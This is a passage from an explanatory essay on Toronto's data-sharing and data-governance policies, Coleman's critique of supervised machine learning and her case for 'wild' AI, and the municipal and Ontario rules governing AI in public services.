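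Asking for her consent would not fix this. Future of Good's *How to break service silos with data*, about a data-sharing experiment in Edmonton, reports the objection that people can't give informed consent if the alternative is going back out into the cold. Many of the organisations there made sure that clients who withdrew consent would not lose services. A similar guarantee in Toronto would only work if the City kept a slower route open for people who preferred to submit their documents to each program separately. It would also help if applicants could see which division had looked at their records and explain a mismatch before it counted against them.

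### Starting with trust

Meanwhile, the City had commissioned the Wellesley Institute, which researches health inequalities, and the Black Health Alliance, a community-led organisation, to propose how Black communities could help govern the City's data. The City posted the resulting *City of Toronto Black Community Data Governance Framework* (Demeke, Worku and colleagues, 2023) in 2024.

The study examined data on race, which the City collects to find out whether its services treat people fairly. Demeke and colleagues reviewed existing models of data governance and held 12 meetings with six City divisions and teams. They also ran eight focus groups with 31 people, including members of Black communities, and an advisory circle of community experts guided their work. They concluded that Black residents would willingly give the City this data only if they saw the City as trustworthy and accountable,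 and if the data led to improvements in their lives.

Their main proposal is a community governance table, a standing group that would guide the City on how to collect, use and protect data about Black residents. The City and Black communities would decide together who sits on it.

Demeke and colleagues also objected that the City treats data sharing as an extra, to consider only in special circumstances. They wanted sharing and access built in from the start, and they too saw a need for standard data-sharing templates. The two teams may disagree about who gets to ask the questions. Suppose the City wanted to combine race with child care and housing records to see whether Black families wait longer for help. Fox's questions would establish which data the analysts need. Members of a governance table could also ask how others might misuse the results, and what the City intended to do if it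 found a gap.

The table's job would be to give guidance, though, and Boston's advisory groups had already shown how little guidance can achieve inside a city government. Demeke and colleagues were aware of this weakness. The table would have more leverage over the divisions if it worked through the City Manager's Office than if it stood alone, like a research ethics board, which would make it more independent but easier to ignore.

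This framework is closer to the City as Platform lab's workshops than the Trusted Data Sharing report is. For that report, the team interviewed staff and recommended what divisions should do for one another. The two approaches could be combined so that residents help decide which purposes are legitimate and divisions share only what those purposes require.

### Toronto's 2024 policy and after

The City of Toronto approved its *Information and Data Governance Policy* on November 28, 2024, and posted it in December. The policy applies to all city divisions and their contractors, but not to elected officials or to city agencies and corporations.

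Under the policy, each set of data has an owner, a division head who is accountable for it and can make and enforce decisions about it. Owners can appoint data stewards, who understand what the data mean and look after their quality, and data custodians, who store and move the data safely. Staff must collect only the data that an identified purpose requires, and division heads must restrict access to people who need it for their work. The policy also calls for common formats, so that systems can exchange data, and for a formal way to detect and fix errors.

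Much of this resembles what Coleman's team recommended, but there is no evidence that the study caused it. The policy's acknowledgements list only City offices, and City staff had begun their own review of gaps in data governance by March 2022, around the time they engaged the researchers. There is stronger evidence that the Black community framework influenced the policy, which names it and directs division heads to follow it when they involve Black communities in decisions about data.

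The policy does not resolve the case of the three incomes. If the head of Children's Services owns one income record and the head of Employment and Social Services owns another, each is accountable for a different figure. The City would still need an agreement between them, or would have to make one person responsible for income data across all three programs.

HSI has continued. In December 2025, the City advertised eight permanent jobs at its application centre, which assesses eligibility for all three programs, according to the City of Toronto's *Caseworker Human Services Integration* (2025). The City also offers residents a single Human Services Account for managing their benefits and applications. Neither the jobs nor the account shows whether the databases behind the account now match. A resident could see all her applications on one screen while Children's Services was still using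 her old income.

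## What does Coleman's argument about machine learning imply for AI in city services?

If Toronto trained an AI system on its benefit records, the system would learn from the out-of-date incomes in them. Coleman's argument about machine learning implies that correcting the incomes would not be enough, because a system trained on a city's records tends to repeat the decisions behind them. She was writing about AI in general, so applying her argument to inspections, benefits or municipal rules is an inference from her work.

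### How past decisions become predictions

Coleman (2021), in *Technology of the Surround*, linked AI to the sensors that now fill large cities. Companies and governments use the sensors' data to train and run AI, and machines increasingly make decisions about people without dealing with them directly. For example, a camera might count cars, and in response one program might change the traffic lights and another might raise the price of parking, without the driver knowing about either program. Coleman called this kind of AI a "technology of the surround", meaning that it is everywhere and hard to bound or govern. People can refuse a particular use, such as military drones, but she thought ethical control was often "local at best" because the contracts and permissions behind AI are so tangled.

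She mainly criticized supervised learning, in which a model is trained on examples labeled with the correct answer. She used an example from the AI researchers Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, in which a model learns to tell Samoyeds, which are fluffy white dogs, from white wolves. People first label a large set of pictures. The model gives each picture a score for every category, a formula measures how far the scores are from the right answer, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. After many rounds, the model can label new pictures.

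This works well for recognizing dogs. But if an employer trains a model on its past hiring, the "correct" answers are the choices its managers made, and a model that reproduces those choices perfectly will also reproduce the managers' prejudices, even if nobody intends any harm. As Coleman put it, such a system "learns to replicate as the future the conditions of the past".

Coleman accepted that sorting can be useful, such as for spotting pneumonia on an X-ray. She also traced this kind of classification to eugenics, citing a 1936 paper by the statistician Ronald Fisher in the *Annals of Eugenics*. That history helps explain her distrust of systems that sort people, but it is little evidence that a particular model is harmful, since the X-ray model also sorts.

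More controversially, Coleman thought that more diverse training data or more transparent algorithms would not fix the bias, and that such repairs often only patch problems after they appear. She wanted designers to ask what a system is for before asking how to make it fairer.

### Two districts with the same number of violations

An invented example, not Coleman's, shows how a model can turn past decisions into predictions. A city has two districts, each with 10,000 buildings, 500 of which break the safety code. Inspectors choose buildings at random within each district and notice every violation, but they visit twice as many buildings in District A.

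| | District A | District B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buildings | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Actual violations | 500 | 500 |
| Buildings inspected | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Violations recorded | 200 | 100 |

The city trains a model on the recorded violations, and the model rates District A as twice as risky. The city then divides next year's 6,000 inspections in proportion to those ratings, so District A gets 4,000 again and District B gets 2,000. If each district still has 500 violations, the inspectors will again record 200 and 100. The new figures seem to confirm the prediction, although the districts are equally safe. If the city sent all its inspectors to District A instead, they would record 300 violations there and none in District B.

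This supports Coleman's first claim, but it also shows that better data can sometimes solve the problem. If the city divides violations by inspections, it gets 5 percent in both districts. Publishing the model would not be enough, because an outsider would also need to know how many buildings the inspectors had visited.

Other errors are harder to fix. Suppose the city now inspects 3,000 buildings in each district, but the inspectors in District B fail to record half the violations. They record 75, while inspectors in District A record 150, so District A still looks twice as risky after the city divides violations by inspections. To find the mistake, the city would have to send the same inspectors to a sample of buildings in both districts.

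Even then, Coleman's question about purpose would remain. The city could use an accurate model to make landlords repair dangerous wiring, or to close illegal basement flats and leave the tenants with nowhere to go. Better data would not settle which of these it should do. This is the most persuasive part of her argument, while her suggestion that technical corrections achieve little is the least persuasive.

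### What Coleman meant by "wild" AI

As an alternative, Coleman proposed making AI "more wild, not less", by which she meant AI that generates new possibilities instead of reproducing familiar ones. She saw the most promise in unsupervised learning, in which a model looks for structure in unlabeled data. Given the records of 20,000 buildings, such a model might group together 300 that share an owner and a type of boiler, a pattern that comparing districts would miss.

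Coleman took the word "surround" from the Black studies theorists Stefano Harney and Fred Moten. In their book *The Undercommons* (2013), the surround is the space outside a colonial fort, beyond the reach of its government. Coleman connected it to "black techné", her term for a tradition in Black art, politics and life of escaping and subverting the categories that those in power impose. The tradition's emblem is the maroon, a person who escaped slavery and lived in the swamps and forests of the Americas. She hoped that AI could also escape systems of command and classification.

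Coleman anticipated and agreed with the objection that Black freedom can't be equated with "mindless machines", but she still thought AI could disrupt the either-or categories used to sort people.

A more serious difficulty for cities is that the maroon escaped from power, whereas a city's AI usually belongs to the city or to a company it has hired. If that AI becomes harder to govern, residents don't become freer and may only find it harder to learn why an inspector came to their door. Coleman used "surround" both for the technology that encloses people and for the space where they might escape control, and she did not explain how a resident would get from one to the other.

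### AlphaGo Zero and the racist chatbots

Her main example of wild AI was AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. An earlier approach had trained programs on human experts' games, but AlphaGo Zero was given only the rules and played against itself, starting with random moves. It adjusted its play according to who won, and within three days it had developed sophisticated strategies, including some that human players had not traditionally used.

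AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that a machine can discover something its makers didn't teach it. It learned by reinforcement, which means trying actions and receiving a reward. Computer scientists usually treat this as separate from unsupervised learning, but Coleman classed it as a form of unsupervised learning while acknowledging that it needs a specific goal and a set of rules. Go has a goal and rules that settle who has won, and the program can play millions of games without hurting anybody. A city has no agreed score for a good housing policy, and it can't learn the effects of evictions by repeated trial without harming families.

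AlphaGo Zero tried moves before it knew whether they were good, and a similar approach could still help with the two districts. The city could reserve some inspections for randomly chosen buildings in both districts and compare the violations found per visit. It would soon find that the districts have the same rate of violations. This is an inference from Coleman's example, and the benefit comes from exploring rather than from leaving the data unlabelled.

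Coleman's language examples weaken her argument. Microsoft's chatbot Tay and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 learned from large amounts of text without human labels, and she conceded that such systems learned racism and sexism from the internet "in record time". GPT-3 was trained to predict the next word in a passage, with the word that actually came next as the correct answer. This required no labels, but the model still learned to reproduce what people had written, which helps explain the racism and sexism.

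Coleman replied that this might be a design choice rather than a flaw in the architecture. If GPT-3 had read Frantz Fanon and other anti-colonial writers, she suggested, it might "speak a different language". That is plausible, but it means changing the training data, which she had said would not fix supervised learning. She could answer that choosing texts for a new purpose differs from adding more varied data for an old one. But the same answer would work for supervised learning, since a city can choose new labels for a new purpose.

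More recent evidence doesn't suggest that the problem has gone away, though it is stronger evidence of poor testing than of bias. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) covers AI Scribe, a group of generative systems that write medical notes from conversations between patients and health workers. During the purchasing process, evaluators found errors, including invented information, in the notes from most of the 20 approved vendors. Nobody had comprehensively evaluated whether the vendors had reduced the risk of bias. The audit shows that the province approved the systems without knowing whether they were biased. It doesn't show whether they were, because the auditor did not measure how the notes differed between groups of patients.

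### Can wilder AI fit with stricter rules?

In her city work, Coleman wanted clear responsibilities and shared stewardship of data. Her trusted data sharing team later proposed that city divisions exchange only the data needed for a defined process. But in unsupervised learning, analysts often collect a lot of data first and find out afterwards what they can learn from it. If Toronto pooled its child care, housing and social assistance records, a program might discover that families tend to lose their child care subsidy after moving house. That would be useful to know, but the team's rule would probably prevent the search because nobody could have named that purpose beforehand.

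A similar conflict arises over categories, because the common data model that Toronto wanted depends on fixed definitions and Coleman's article is largely a protest against fixed categories. She did not discuss either conflict, and the article came out before the data sharing report.

Coleman wrote in the article that, in practice, "the need to audit persists", especially for supervised learning. She also wanted developers to keep producing "datasheets for datasets", documents that explain where data came from and how people collected it. She saw no basis yet for trust and experimentation, and thought there might never be one. She therefore wanted people to explore wild AI as a possibility, and did not suggest that cities should stop checking the systems they already use.

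A datasheet would have helped with the two districts by showing that inspectors visited 4,000 buildings in one and 2,000 in the other. In that case, the datasheet, an ordinary precaution that Coleman mentions near the end of her article, is more useful than the wild AI she spends most of the article defending.

Cities could also separate exploring options from deciding individual cases, although Coleman did not propose this. A program could generate dozens of possible bus networks, including strange ones, for residents and planners to compare. A bad suggestion would do no harm if people caught it before the city adopted it. For decisions about a particular family's benefits, the city would limit itself to defined purposes, check the data and name an official who can correct mistakes.

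Coleman may say more about this in *AI in the World: perils and possibilities of a General Purpose Technology*. An undated Knowledge Media Design Institute biography, still online in January 2026, says she is working on the book. It is unclear whether the book has since been published.

### Predicting homelessness without scoring people

Coleman's ideas come closest to a working city system in a project with Shion Guha, an assistant professor of information and computer science at the University of Toronto. They plan to study how Toronto's data on homelessness could help the City provide services more fairly, building on a two-year partnership with Toronto Shelter and Support Services. The university's School of Cities is supporting the project with a Catalyst grant, worth up to $50,000.

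The project rejects "reductive client-level scoring", in which a conventional model might score each shelter client's risk of staying homeless. It treats risk as arising between people and services with limited resources. For example, a mother might spend months in a shelter because she has a health problem, or because the city has no affordable flat large enough for her children. A personal score could make both situations look like facts about her, whereas a model that included the supply of flats could show when the City needs more housing.

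The researchers plan to obtain and clean records from the City's Shelter Management Information System, then combine the figures with caseworkers' notes. They will look for themes in the notes and use machine learning to test which information best indicates the needs of different groups. They also want to map what information the City collects at each stage of a person's contact with the shelters. Participants will help design the models, and the team plans to publish its code, policy briefs and privacy-protected datasets.

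The project still uses supervised or unsupervised analysis of the City's own records, so it could reproduce their gaps. For example, caseworkers may write long notes about some clients and almost nothing about others. Publishing the data is also risky because a combination of dates, family size and shelter stays could identify someone even without a name. But the project changes the question that the model is used to answer, as Coleman's article recommends. The School of Cities describes planned work, so it is too early to say whether any shelter will work differently.

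### Toronto's rules on algorithms

Toronto's Digital Infrastructure Strategic Framework (DISF) already accepts much of Coleman's first claim. In the section on algorithms, the City warns that systems based on historical data can amplify inequalities of race, class and gender. It proposes checking the quality of data and AI systems before public use, setting up safeguards to prevent, detect and remedy unlawful discrimination, and restricting systems whose potential discrimination it can't reduce. It also proposes a public AI registry that would tell residents how the City uses AI and how they might come across it. It is unclear whether the City has built one.

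The framework's stated aim is for algorithms to produce more "efficient, accurate, consistent and interpretable decisions". The model of the two districts is consistent, because it favours the same district every year, and easy to interpret, because it only counts violations. A registry entry would reveal the mistake only if it explained how the inspectors chose the buildings.

Coleman's question about purpose is also relevant to the DISF, under which officials should consider non-technical alternatives when making decisions about technology. Before buying a model to rank buildings, the City could ask whether hiring more inspectors would do more good. The City's technology must align with the framework, but on this point officials need only consider the alternatives, and a division could still choose the model after doing so.

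The City of Toronto gives more detailed instructions for generative AI. Under its *Guidance for the Responsible Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), staff and contractors may use only approved tools, chiefly Microsoft's chat assistant. They must not enter personal information, must check the results for errors and bias, and must not let generated content influence "a significant or impactful decision". The City can monitor how staff use these tools and block risky tools.

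The City's most specific rules therefore cover systems like GPT-3, which are closer to Coleman's wild AI, and not the supervised models that she criticised most. The guidance prohibits an employee from asking a chatbot which landlord to prosecute, but not from using a conventional risk score to decide, although privacy law, human rights rules and the DISF would still apply. City agencies can also have their own policies, such as the Toronto Public Library's *Artificial Intelligence Policy*.

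The province's experience suggests that even clear instructions may not be enough. Ontario's public service also approved a single generative AI website, Microsoft Copilot Chat. The Auditor General of Ontario found that it accounted for 6 percent of staff's use of popular generative AI sites between April and August 2025, and that only 3 percent of staff had completed the training on responsible AI. Toronto may be doing better, but having a written rule isn't evidence that it is.

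### Ontario's law and its missing regulations

Ontario's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* could turn some of Toronto's principles into legal duties. It lets the Province require public bodies, including municipalities, to tell the public about their use of AI, manage its risks and put a person in charge of oversight. The Province can also ban particular uses. The Act came into force on January 29, 2025, but its AI duties apply only to bodies the Province names in regulations.

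By March 2026, the Province had issued no regulation on AI, according to the law firm Hicks Morley's update *New Public Sector Cybersecurity Governance & Student Digital Information Transparency Obligations* (2026). Two other regulations under the Act took effect on July 1. They cover cyber security at bodies such as hospitals and universities, and what school boards must tell families about sharing students' data. Neither applies to city governments. Christopher Parsons, research director at the Ontario privacy commissioner's office, called the law "no more than an empty shell" (Urosevic, *Ontario’s AI Law is an ‘empty shell’, privacy watchdog warns*, 2026). In September, the OECD's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* (2026) still described the Act as a foundation with powers to make regulations.

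The Province's Responsible Use of AI Directive is binding on ministries and provincial agencies. It requires AI use to be non-discriminatory, and requires ministries to train and test systems on representative data. The Government of Ontario's web guide *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act* only suggests that other organisations draw on the directive's principles. The Province has not named any uses of AI that it considers unacceptable.

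Ontario plans to use facial recognition to verify people who register for online services. The Auditor General of Ontario found that the vendor's test sample was too small and did not represent the province's population, so some groups might face more rejections or delays. Better testing could reveal these differences, and Coleman's doubts about technical repairs are no reason to skip it. But her argument also raises the question of whether people should need a face scan to use these services online, which accuracy tests cannot answer.

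Toronto could adopt stricter rules without waiting for the Province. It already has a policy on privacy impact assessments, which examine the risks of a project before it starts. The Province made these assessments compulsory for its own institutions from July 2025, but not for municipalities (Cardy, 2025, *Ontario’s new public sector cybersecurity and AI law now in force*).

New provincial regulations would help residents less than they might expect, because under the Act, a public body's failure to follow the rules does not make its decisions invalid. If the City broke a future rule on AI when it stopped a family's child care subsidy, the family would need another legal ground to overturn the decision.
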